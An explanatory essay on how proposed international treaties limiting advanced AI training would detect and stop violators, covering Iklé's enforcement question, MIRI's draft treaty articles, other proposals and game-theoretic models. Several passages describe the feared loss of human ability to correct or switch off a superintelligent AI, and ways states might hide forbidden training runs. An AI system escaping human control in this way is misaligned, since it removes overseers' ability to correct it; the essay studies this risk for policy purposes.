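# The enforcement gap in AI treaties: from detecting a violation to stopping the violator

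## What is the gap between detecting a violation and stopping it?

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Enforcement means acting to end a violation or to make the violator lose more than it gains. The enforcement gap arises when a government knows that another state is breaking a rule but lacks the means or the will to stop it. This gap matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because researchers and some politicians now propose international limits on the most advanced systems, and most of the detailed work behind those proposals concerns how to detect violations.

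The best-known statement of the problem is "After Detection—What?", an article Fred Iklé published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. Iklé was an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. At the time, the debate over a proposed nuclear test ban centered on how to detect violations. Iklé asked what a violator would have to fear after being caught. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes the core of his answer, which is that even a very high chance of detection will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

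Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors catch 95 of every 100 violators, but the injured states act against only one in ten of those caught. A would-be violator then faces a 9.5 percent chance of a penalty. Perfect inspection would raise that chance only to 10 percent, while doubling the chance of a response would raise it to 19 percent.

*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960), a memorandum for the research institute RAND, sorts the possible consequences of a violation into four types: a reaction by world opinion, a political reaction by the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration. Iklé expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. He expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and to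 be hard to keep up. If the injured country only rearms to where it would have been without the agreement, a violator that is caught is no worse off than before, and one that escapes notice is ahead. Only punishment beyond restoration, such as a lasting military build-up by the other side, gives the violator something to lose.

Such punishment also burdens the country that imposes it, and Iklé doubted that Western democracies would bear this. Their citizens would have to pay more for defence and accept the risk of a sharper arms race. Their governments would first have to persuade the public with evidence that looked authoritative and impartial. The injured country might also have other dealings with the violator, and Iklé expected it to hesitate before endangering long-term policies over a past breach. A violator can foresee all of this and use the weaknesses of international organisations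 to cause delays.

Forty years after Iklé wrote, Roberts thought the tools had improved. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, several of them with standing bodies to handle complaints, and many states had complied with much of what they had signed. But he also found marked violations in every decade since Iklé. He thought the grounds for hope depended on whether the major powers cared enough about the agreements to act together.

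### What the limits would apply to

Developers create modern AI systems through training runs, in which they pass enormous amounts of data through a model and adjust its internal numbers step by step until its output improves. The largest runs use many thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, in data centres for weeks or months. A run's size is measured by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that the chips perform, which is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their working speed and the length of the run.

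Proposals tend to state their limits in FLOP because inspectors can check that kind of number. The science of testing finished systems for danger is young, so proposals use the size of the training run as a proxy for risk. Chips are easier to track than software or ideas because they are physical objects with a narrow supply chain, as Scher and Thiergart explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). But better algorithms change how much capability a given amount of computing produces, so a run can stay under the limit and still produce something the limit was meant to prevent. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, treats this problem separately from cheating. Scher and Thiergart add that future agreements may have to cover what developers do with a model after the main run. Their report deliberately leaves out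 enforcement, but a later draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with which both researchers were affiliated, covers it.

The strictest proposals aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and Thiergart write that a growing number of experts believe advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. The main fear is that people might be unable to correct or switch off a system that outthinks them. Some in the AI industry share this fear. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

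Many researchers dispute this. But if it is even partly right, it undermines Iklé's scheme, in which the injured side has time to rearm after a breach. Once a forbidden training run has produced an uncontrollable system or an insurmountable lead, rearming can restore little. The violator must therefore be detected and stopped within the breakout time, which is the time it needs to get from its first forbidden step to the capability the agreement exists to prevent.

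### From breach to halt

Six things have to go right to stop a violation. Someone must obtain evidence, attribute the act to a party, judge that it breaks the agreement, decide to respond, and carry out the response, and the response must work. If each step had an independent 80% chance of success, all six would succeed about 26% of the time.

Evidence of a forbidden training run would come mostly from chips, buildings and electricity. Large data centres are hard to hide, so Scher and Thiergart expect a state that wants to conceal its training to avoid them. It could instead link many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each to train one model. They therefore put more faith in tracking chips from the factory onwards than in searching for secret buildings, although smuggled chips could escape tracking.

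A run is harder to attribute when its operators split it among several firms or countries than when the chips all sit on one state's territory, because each part may look innocent to the authorities who can see it. Remote access makes attribution harder still. The US government has already had to write rules for Chinese organisations that rent advanced chips in data centres abroad without buying any, as TechRadar reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

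Judging whether a state has violated a treaty is less technical than it looks. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year, and Washington was asking for seven. Seismology could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit doubtful sites, and every visit was also an opportunity to spy. The War on the Rocks article draws a lesson for AI from this episode. Each government chose its number based on how much remaining uncertainty it thought it should accept, and neither number came from a seismologist. The two sides never agreed on a number, and they also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive inspection.

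An inspector of data centres would face the same sort of choice. In Scher and Thiergart's account, the operator would show what most of its chips had been doing and then argue that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a forbidden run, so somebody would have to decide how many are too many. More access would reduce the unexplained hours, but inspectors who see enough to rule out a violation may also learn how a rival's best laboratory works and how fast the country could mobilise its computing power. Some doubt will therefore remain, and governments that would rather not act can use it as an excuse. Roberts recalls the Reagan administration's "Yellow Rain" charge that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, which left many allies convinced that Washington could not keep its evidence straight. He also suspects that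 allies sometimes find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to agree to penalties. In the US–China agreement imagined in the War on the Rocks article, the parties settle beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. That would shorten the dispute, but somebody would still have to establish that a breach had occurred.

If the finding stands, governments must still decide to respond, and many may see little reason to. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) showed little interest in North Korea's violation, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's, because the cheating did not endanger them. AI could be different, since an uncontrollable system would harm every state, but this would motivate only governments that believe in the danger. A government that sees AI chiefly as a source of wealth and power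 will conclude from a forbidden run that a rival is getting ahead, and may start one of its own. The UN Security Council, the last resort under several arms control treaties, can't be relied on to settle the matter either, because the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both hold vetoes.

Stopping a violation requires measures that work against the particular violator and take effect within the breakout time. Cutting off chip sales, for example, does nothing about the chips a state already owns. Sanctions also require many governments to stay united for as long as the violator resists, which was Iklé's main worry about them.

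Even vigorous action may not have the intended effect. Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator in the North Korean nuclear crisis of the 1990s, said sanctions were instrumental in getting Pyongyang to make the decisions Washington wanted, and Roberts cites this as a success. But North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Pressure had changed the country's behaviour for some years, which has some value, but under a treaty banning superintelligence, a few years' delay would be a poor result if the violator then built one.

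### Who would have to be stopped

Most verification research focuses on the secret cheater, which stays in the agreement, collects the benefits and relies on the early steps failing. Better chip tracking, inspections and whistleblower protection all directly address this kind of cheating.

A state that withdraws openly announces that it is leaving and then does what the agreement forbade, so nobody needs inspectors to establish the fact. It may not have breached the agreement either, since arms control treaties commonly let a party leave after giving notice. Enforcement then depends entirely on the decision to respond and what comes after it. A cheater and a state that withdraws to build what the agreement forbids are both defectors, but a plan that deals with one can be useless against the other. Both cheating and withdrawal can happen under a single treaty. The United States detected a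 Russian violation of the INF Treaty, a US–Soviet ban on ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, and later withdrew from it.

A holdout never joined the treaty, so it has broken no promise and owes the members no explanation. Members can offer it reasons to join or withhold things it wants. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a mild form of withholding by barring members from selling outsiders certain chemicals that have military uses but are also needed by ordinary industry. Whether a similar rule for AI chips would hurt a holdout depends on how well it can make its own.

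Treaties bind states, but private companies do much of the work at the frontier of AI. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes the leading AI laboratories as powerful actors that can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design rules. Still, a company is subject to some government's laws, and it is probably the easiest of the four to stop if that government is willing to use its courts and police. The US government has so far preferred promises, such as the voluntary White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026. If a government shields its company, other states have to deal with that government instead.

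### What exists in late 2026

So far the two leading AI powers have agreed to talk. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Neither measure limits what either country may build. A first session took place that month within their trade talks, and *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News), gave 27 November as the confirmed date of the next. Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting includes that understanding, and TechRadar noted that neither government had explained how anyone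 would monitor compliance. A binding cap seems unlikely while Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. China's representative, by contrast, called for restrictions at the UN Security Council in September, as CNews reported in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Iklé's question has nevertheless come up in a small way. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) listed topics for the November round, including what should happen when a side fails to report an incident.

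## What do proposed AI treaties say should happen to a violator?

In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a full draft treaty with detailed rules for dealing with violators. The treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Those two countries would form its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could later admit others. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips and supervise training.

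Members would have to prevent any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is low compared with recent training runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP. A violator could therefore exceed the limit with methods that many companies already know.

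Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for detecting secret violations "do not prevent overt violations". For overt violations, they rely on enforcement and on nonproliferation, mainly export controls that keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from outsiders.

The mildest responses apply to the monitored data centres. The technical body can refuse to approve a run, or order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities. If nobody can verify what a facility's chips are doing, the facility must shut down. A government that discovers a forbidden run on its territory must report and halt it, and must have laws that punish the researchers or companies responsible. These measures all assume that the host government cooperates, and Articles XI and XII cover cases where it may not.

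### From complaint to ruling

Under Article XI, a member that suspects another of a violation sends it a complaint and informs the council. The accused government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complainant can ask the council to intervene and request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the council approves the inspection, the host has 24 hours to open the site, though the host has a say in choosing the inspectors.

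If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or tighter restrictions, or make the violator give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", the draft's term for sabotage, seizure or military action against a forbidden AI project. The draft doesn't set a penalty for each type of breach, so the council would have to negotiate the response after each finding.

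Scher and colleagues took the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for a reply, and shortened the deadline to five because AI moves faster. They hope the process is quick enough that governments will wait for a ruling before acting alone, which may be optimistic. An H100, the Nvidia chip the draft uses as its unit of measurement, performs about 989 trillion operations a second. Ten thousand of them, worth roughly $300 million at the 2025 price the draft gives, could reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 56 hours at half their rated speed. If a rival complained on the first day of the run, the operators could pass twice the limit before their government had to reply. A run of that size might not produce anything dangerous, and nobody knows what size would. The reply is also only the first stage, and Article XI sets no deadline for the council's ruling.

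The voting rule is a bigger problem. Inspections, findings and penalties all need consensus on the council, and neither Article III, which sets up the council, nor Article XI requires a member to step aside when it is accused. China could therefore block an inspection of a Chinese site and any finding that it had broken the agreement, and the United States could do the same. These are the two countries most able to build superintelligence, and the procedure would work against either one only if it voted against itself. The procedure could be formidable against a third country, since a ruling would mean that Washington and Beijing had agreed on it.

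The drafters chose this design because they expect powerful states to join only if membership serves their security and economic interests, and a council that could outvote the United States or China might never be formed.

### Protective actions

Article XII lets any single member act without the council's approval, even when the council is deadlocked. It doesn't require any member to act, so they could all decline.

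The acting state needs "credible evidence" that a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits, or imminently intends to. The draft does not define credible evidence or name a body to weigh it beforehand, so the acting state decides for itself whether its evidence is credible. It also does not have to prove the violator's aim, because Article II requires members to assume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits aims at superintelligence. Evidence of a secret training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's could therefore meet the test. The main safeguard against an air strike in response to such a run is the requirement that any action be necessary and proportionate.

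Under the draft, milder measures normally come first: trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state may skip them in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A forbidden run could finish within days or weeks, so a government that wanted to strike early could usually claim this exception.

The forceful measures include sabotaging AI development through cyber operations, seizing chip clusters, disabling or destroying AI hardware by military action, and physically disabling facilities. The acting state must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves it much discretion. It may not use the operation to gain territory or resources or to change a regime. As soon as security permits, it must also publish a statement explaining the operation's purpose, its targets, and the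 conditions for ending it.

The action must end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, when someone verifies that the violator has surrendered or destroyed the relevant chips or equipment, or when the acting state decides that the threat has passed. The United States and China, as the two council members, can each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could obstruct a certificate that would end its own operation. The violator's surest way to stop an attack would therefore be to surrender or destroy the hardware.

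The council reviews every protective action afterwards. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can use the Article XI measures against the state that acted. The consensus rule applies here too, so a council member could block any finding against itself, while a small member might face penalties for a reckless strike.

In return for these limits, members promise not to treat a measured protective action as a provocation or to retaliate against it. This promise binds the target only if the target is a member. A government that signs would be agreeing in advance to accept an attack on its own data centres, and few governments seem likely to honour that once attacked.

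Scher and colleagues note that similar agreements often leave the threat of force unspoken. They spell it out because they think deterrence is central to the agreement and works better when everyone understands the consequences, and because written rules may restrain misuse. Both points have some merit. But Iklé's difficulty remains, because a would-be violator cares whether anyone will use the permission. The no-retaliation promise makes a response less risky among members, but a government would still have to decide that stopping the run was worth a possible war. The draft's precedents are sanctions, sabotage and air strikes against Iran and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and neither country had nuclear weapons. It is also unclear whether Article XII fits the UN Charter, and how far a member acting alone differs from one using unilateral force.

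### The exit clause

Article XV lets a member leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, which is standard wording in arms control. The member must give 12 months' notice, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. During those months, it must help the coalition ensure that the member can't build dangerous AI after leaving.

This duty mainly requires a country that leaves to send every "covered chip cluster" and all advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, into custody that the council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. A covered cluster is any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A country that left would therefore lose the computers behind its ordinary AI services as well as any it might use for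 a forbidden run.

The drafters acknowledge that this clause goes beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. It would strongly discourage a government that had merely tired of inspections from leaving. But a government that leaves in order to build superintelligence has a strong reason to keep its chips, and the clause contains no means of taking them. Its refusal to give them up would still serve as a warning to the other members, because it would be breaking the agreement during the notice period, while still a member. After that, the coalition would have to rely on Article XII, which continues to apply to states that have left.

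Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, citing North Korea, which left the NPT and kept building weapons despite UN sanctions. They also mention stronger barriers, such as switches that would let each side permanently shut off the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft. The severe exit terms might also discourage governments from joining, since a country that signed would agree to lose most of its AI industry if it later withdrew.

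Letting members keep chips also affects enforcement. The drafters considered the objection that existing chips make breakout time too short. If countries decommissioned those chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others far longer to intervene. The drafters allowed the chips so that people could keep using today's AI, and they say they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce would be enough. The draft can provide much of that verification but cannot ensure that governments have the will to enforce.

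### Three versions of the same plan

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its Articles XI, XII and XV have nearly the same wording as MIRI's November text and include the same deadlines and forceful measures, but the institutions around them are very different.

The book version would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with an Executive Council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no vetoes, and a conference of all members, with one vote each, would elect the other ten. A majority could approve a challenge inspection or find a violation, so if all 15 voted, eight governments could rule against the United States or China. MIRI's November text removes that possibility in favor of a structure the two powers might accept.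 This may matter less than it seems, because someone would still have to enforce a majority ruling against a superpower.

The drafts also differ in how the use of force is reviewed. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft requires the council to report each protective action to the conference of all members, but the November text does not. The book version also uses "shall" for most of the duties in Article XII, such as trying milder measures first, while the November text uses the present tense. Treaty drafters normally use "shall" to mark a binding obligation, so the November wording leaves more room for argument. The main difference between the exit clauses is that the agency supervises a withdrawing party's chips in the book version, while the technical body and council members do so in the November text.

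The May 2026 summary differs from the November text in ways that could mislead someone who reads only the summary. In it, MIRI counts trade restrictions, visa bans and appeals to the Security Council as protective actions, while Article XII lists them as steps that normally come before protective actions. MIRI also writes that members may use force only in emergencies or after exhausting the alternatives, but Article XII requires only that states try other approaches first, not that they exhaust them. On the exit clause, MIRI omits a departing state's specific duty to export or disable its chips and its continued exposure to protective actions. MIRI calls the summary informal and very abbreviated, so these differences probably come from compression rather than a change of policy.

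### Treaties that stop earlier

Other proposals offer much less for dealing with a government that refuses to comply. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) recommend a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which developers could train models above a set size only if the models passed outside tests. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would choose the size threshold and run the most sensitive tests. If they judged a model's risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure its development paused.

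According to the abstract, the institutes have authority to pause development, but the detailed provisions make governments ultimately responsible for enforcement. This works when a government wants to restrain a company, but the provisions contain no further step if the government itself wants the model. The tests might also come from an interested party. Scholefield and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that an institute may get the deepest access only to models made in its own country, so others would have to accept its test results. The same state could then be responsible for the developer, the test and the pause.

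The review by Scholefield and colleagues does identify trade restrictions as a possible way to enforce a treaty. In a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, an international organisation would certify that states meet its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A state that lost its certificate would lose access to markets. Scholefield and colleagues rate trade and benefit-sharing as the two most promising incentives for an agreement, and they cite research that found treaties more effective when they concerned trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms. Their own proposed treaty does not include a trade rule.

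An earlier draft, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), has the same upper limit as the MIRI agreement, 10^24 FLOP, but far weaker consequences for violators. Members would report suspected violators to the UN Security Council and investigate credible threats. They would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and promise to negotiate over an agency to enforce the treaty. A member could leave after six months' notice without giving up any chips. The text has no clause on sanctions or force, so both would depend on the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto them.

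Miotti includes one practical idea that the MIRI articles on violations lack. Each member would have to prepare an emergency plan for halting dangerous AI work and test it regularly. The plan would have to show, for example, that the state could stop a training run before or immediately after it crossed the limit. Such drills would help most with a company on the state's own territory. They could also shorten the time between deciding to act and acting.

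*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and others, would impose a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. National agencies, corporate oversight and an international treaty would enforce it. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the plan's logic clear but objects that the plan mostly sets aside political enforcement and incentives.

| Proposal | Who decides | Sanctions | Force |
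|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement, Scher and colleagues | US–China council by consensus; any member alone under Article XII | Council can call for them; members can impose them | Allowed as a last resort, sooner in emergencies |
| Book version, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 15-member council by majority; any member alone under Article XII | As in the MIRI agreement | As in the MIRI agreement |
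| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, Scholefield and colleagues | Safety institutes judge the risk; governments pause the work | None in the provisions | No clause |
| Compute-cap treaty, Miotti | Members negotiate; suspected violators go to the Security Council | No clause | No clause |
| *A Narrow Path*, as *Local detours on a narrow path* describes it | National agencies, corporate oversight and a treaty | Enforcement mostly left abstract | Enforcement mostly left abstract |

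### Where verification research stops

The research on verification does not fill these gaps. Scher and Thiergart's 2024 report leaves out enforcement, benefit-sharing and the conditions for withdrawal. They focus on secret violations, though they note that some of their mechanisms would also prevent open ones. Other mechanisms depend on someone else to respond. Tamper-evident seals on chips, for example, help reveal a violator but do not stop the tampering, so Scher and Thiergart say the seals need to be paired with enforcement.

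Scher and Thiergart say verification and enforcement should aim to make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. A hundredfold delay would stretch the 56-hour run on 10,000 chips to nearly eight months, enough time for sanctions to begin and for governments to debate what else to do. They also assume that the major powers already have strong political will, comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. That assumption is reasonable for a study of whether inspectors could do their job, but Iklé thought governments would lack such resolve after a breach.

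## Can an agreement hold without an outside enforcer?

No world government can compel the United States or China to keep a treaty, so a limit on AI that binds them would have to be self-enforcing, meaning each party keeps it because it expects to lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Political scientists usually study such agreements with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both cheat than if neither does.

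Here the players are two states that have agreed to limit AI training. Four letters stand for what a state can get in one round of the game:

- R, the reward, is each state's payoff when both keep the limit.
- T, the temptation, is the payoff of a state that breaks the limit while the other keeps it.
- P, the punishment, is each state's payoff when both break the limit and race.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a state that keeps the limit while the other breaks it.

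A state gets its highest payoff (T) if it races while the other complies, followed by the payoffs if both comply (R), if both race (P), and if it complies while the other races (S). If there is only one round, both states race and get P, although both would have preferred R.

When two states deal with each other repeatedly, each risks losing future cooperation if it breaks the agreement. Suppose each state keeps the limit until the other breaks it, and then never cooperates again, a strategy game theorists call the grim trigger. How much this threat matters depends on the discount factor, d, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a state values the next round compared with the present one. If a round lasts a year and d is 0.9, a payoff next year is worth 90% as much to the state as the same payoff now.

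A state that always cooperates gets R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A state that cheats gets T once and P in every later round, or T + dP/(1 − d) in total. Cooperation therefore pays when

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what a state gains by cheating in the first round, and the bottom is how far its payoff drops once punishment begins. If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, the fraction is 0.5, so the agreement holds as long as both states value next year at least half as much as this year.

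An agreement can hold even if punishment is delayed. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) combines the time taken to detect a breach and the time taken to respond into a single delay. If the cheat receives T for k rounds before anyone reacts, the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the same payoffs and d at 0.9, the agreement survives a delay of six rounds but not seven.

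Fearon considers the 1963 test ban self-enforcing because each side could easily tell whether the other had resumed testing in the atmosphere and could then do the same. It helped that no state could have won the Cold War with a few tests before the other side replied.

### When a single breach can win

The grim trigger works only if the injured state can still punish. Fearon points out that this condition may not hold in civil wars, because a faction that gains power under a peace settlement can destroy or permanently weaken its opponents with a single defection. A state that built superintelligence first might be able to do the same to its rivals.

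Two more letters bring this possibility into the condition. Let q be the chance that a defector wins outright before anyone can stop it, and W the total value of winning, including all later rounds. If the attempt fails, the usual punishment follows. Assume also that inspectors notice every breach at once. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes a case for something close to this, arguing that on-site inspectors could make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide. Cooperation then holds if

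R/(1 − d) ≥ T + d[qW + (1 − q)P/(1 − d)].

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers here are only an illustration. R stays at 3, P at 1, T at 5 and d at 0.9, and W is 100. Cooperation is then worth 30. If a defector can never win, defection is worth 14 and the agreement holds. If the defector has a 20% chance of winning, defection is worth 30.2 and the agreement fails, even though everyone sees the breach. The break-even chance of winning is just under 20%.

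Better detection alone can't fix this, because q depends on whether anyone can stop the violator within the breakout time. But enforcement doesn't have to be perfect. In this example, governments would need to be able to stop about four attempts in five.

Winning may also be worth less than it looks. Suppose the defector expects a 10% chance that its system escapes control, at a loss of 100. W then falls to 80 (90% of 100 minus 10% of 100). At q = 0.2, defection is worth 26.6, and the agreement holds. The table extends the example to other values of q. Its last column gives the expected chance of losing control above which a would-be defector would prefer to cooperate.

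| Chance of winning, q | Value of defecting if control is certain | Value of defecting with a 10% chance of losing control | Chance of losing control needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 | None |
| 0.2 | 30.2 | 26.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 38.3 | 32.9 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 54.5 | 45.5 | 27% |
| 1 | 95 | 77 | 36% |

Fear of losing control can therefore partly replace enforcement, but a state that thinks it is likely to win needs much more of that fear to be deterred. A 10% risk of losing control is more than enough when q is 0.2 but too little when q is 0.3.

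Patience helps less here than in the ordinary repeated game, where states that care enough about the future can sustain any agreement that both prefer to racing. Here, a patient state also cares more about permanent dominance. At d = 0.9, a prize of 100 is worth the same as 10 a round forever. If winning brings 10 a round, the agreement fails whenever q is above about 22%, however patient the states are.

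Unequal terms make an agreement harder to sustain, because the state with the poorer deal has less to lose by breaking it. Suppose a freeze on AI development gave the leading state a payoff of 4 per round and the trailing state 2. The trailing state would defect once its chance of winning passed about 7%, and the leader once its own chance passed about 32%. But the leader probably has the better chance of winning, so it isn't clear which would defect first.

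The example favors cooperation by assuming that each state expects the other to keep the limit. If each feared that the other might defect and win, keeping the limit would be worth less than 30, and the agreement would fail at a lower q.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma at all?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions it finds behind calls for the United States to race to superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give the state that builds it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, understand this, and put their own survival first. The paper doesn't defend either assumption, but argues that anyone who accepts both should want to avoid a race.

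They give three reasons. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. A system able to overpower every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and its makers would have little time to develop controls, because it would have to improve very quickly to give such an advantage. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have enough power to end democracy at home.

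If these dangers are large enough, a state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, so R is greater than T. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back, 2 for a state that races alone, 1 for each state if both race, and 0 for a state that holds back alone. A state's only reason to race is fear that the other will. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Verification that is far from perfect could then be enough, and Katzke and Futerman think strong enforcement is unlikely to be needed.

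The worked example supports part of this, since enough fear of losing control makes defection worth less than 30 at any q. But their own example shows how much the conclusion depends on the numbers. In it, the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. Restraint would be the better choice only if verification brought the 20% below 10%, which means Washington would need to be more than 90% confident in Chinese restraint. That is a far higher standard than one in nine, and inspectors might struggle to meet it.

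The payoffs also implicitly include some enforcement, because one of the three dangers is that rivals will attack. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the prospect of such a conflict "may be enforcement enough." A government that doubted anyone would bomb a nuclear power's data centres would discount this danger, and would have to be deterred mainly by the other two.

The main difficulty is that leaders may not see the risk this way. Katzke and Futerman expect the fear of conflict to be enough only once political leaders commonly understand how dangerous a race would be. A Lawfare essay that also opposes an AI race reports that participants in the race believe the winner will "rule the world." A leader who believes this and has little fear of losing control will put a high value on W and face something much closer to a prisoner's dilemma. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, a post on the Effective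 Altruism Forum, describes a scenario in which a treaty with China becomes politically thinkable only after the US government "wakes up" to the existential risk. A government could well recognise AI's military value before it recognises that danger.

Both governments would have to fear losing control of a superintelligence for as long as the agreement lasted. One government confident that it could keep control would be enough to break the agreement, and neither can see directly what the other believes. Progress in safety research could also weaken the agreement if it gave leaders that confidence. In the worked example with q at 0.25, the agreement holds if the would-be defector expects a 10% chance of losing control, but fails if it expects 9%.

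### Do treaties need punishment?

The managerial school in political science, whose leading members included Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, holds that states mostly keep their treaties without much enforcement. When states fall short, the school usually blames ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skill, or social and economic changes that governments can't control. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that the right standard for a treaty is an acceptable overall level of compliance, not strict compliance.

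The school's remedies are better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. Its members distrust sanctions, which cost a lot, risk a chain of retaliation, and are available mainly to great powers.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance with treaties is high, but argue that this is because states tend to sign treaties they already expect to keep. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras in a district that cut rehearsals by 75% make about as many mistakes in concerts as those in another district, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals switched to easier music.

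Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their illustrative model, two states begin with tariffs of 100%. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5% needs only the threat of two rounds of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even a threat to retaliate forever can't support a cut of more than about 37%. To deter a breach, a punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the breach benefits it, whether or not this seems fair.

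The arms control record partly supports Downs and colleagues. SALT I, the US–Soviet agreement of 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at existing levels but let both sides improve their weapons. SALT II would have let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%. The INF Treaty and the START agreement on long-range weapons count against Downs and colleagues, because they went much deeper without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that it is hard to tell how deep these agreements were, because that requires a comparison with the plans of the Soviet system, which soon ceased to exist. A treaty without written penalties may also rest on an unwritten threat. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai credits Downs and colleagues with showing that the expectation of punishment helped sustain some US–Soviet agreements of this kind.

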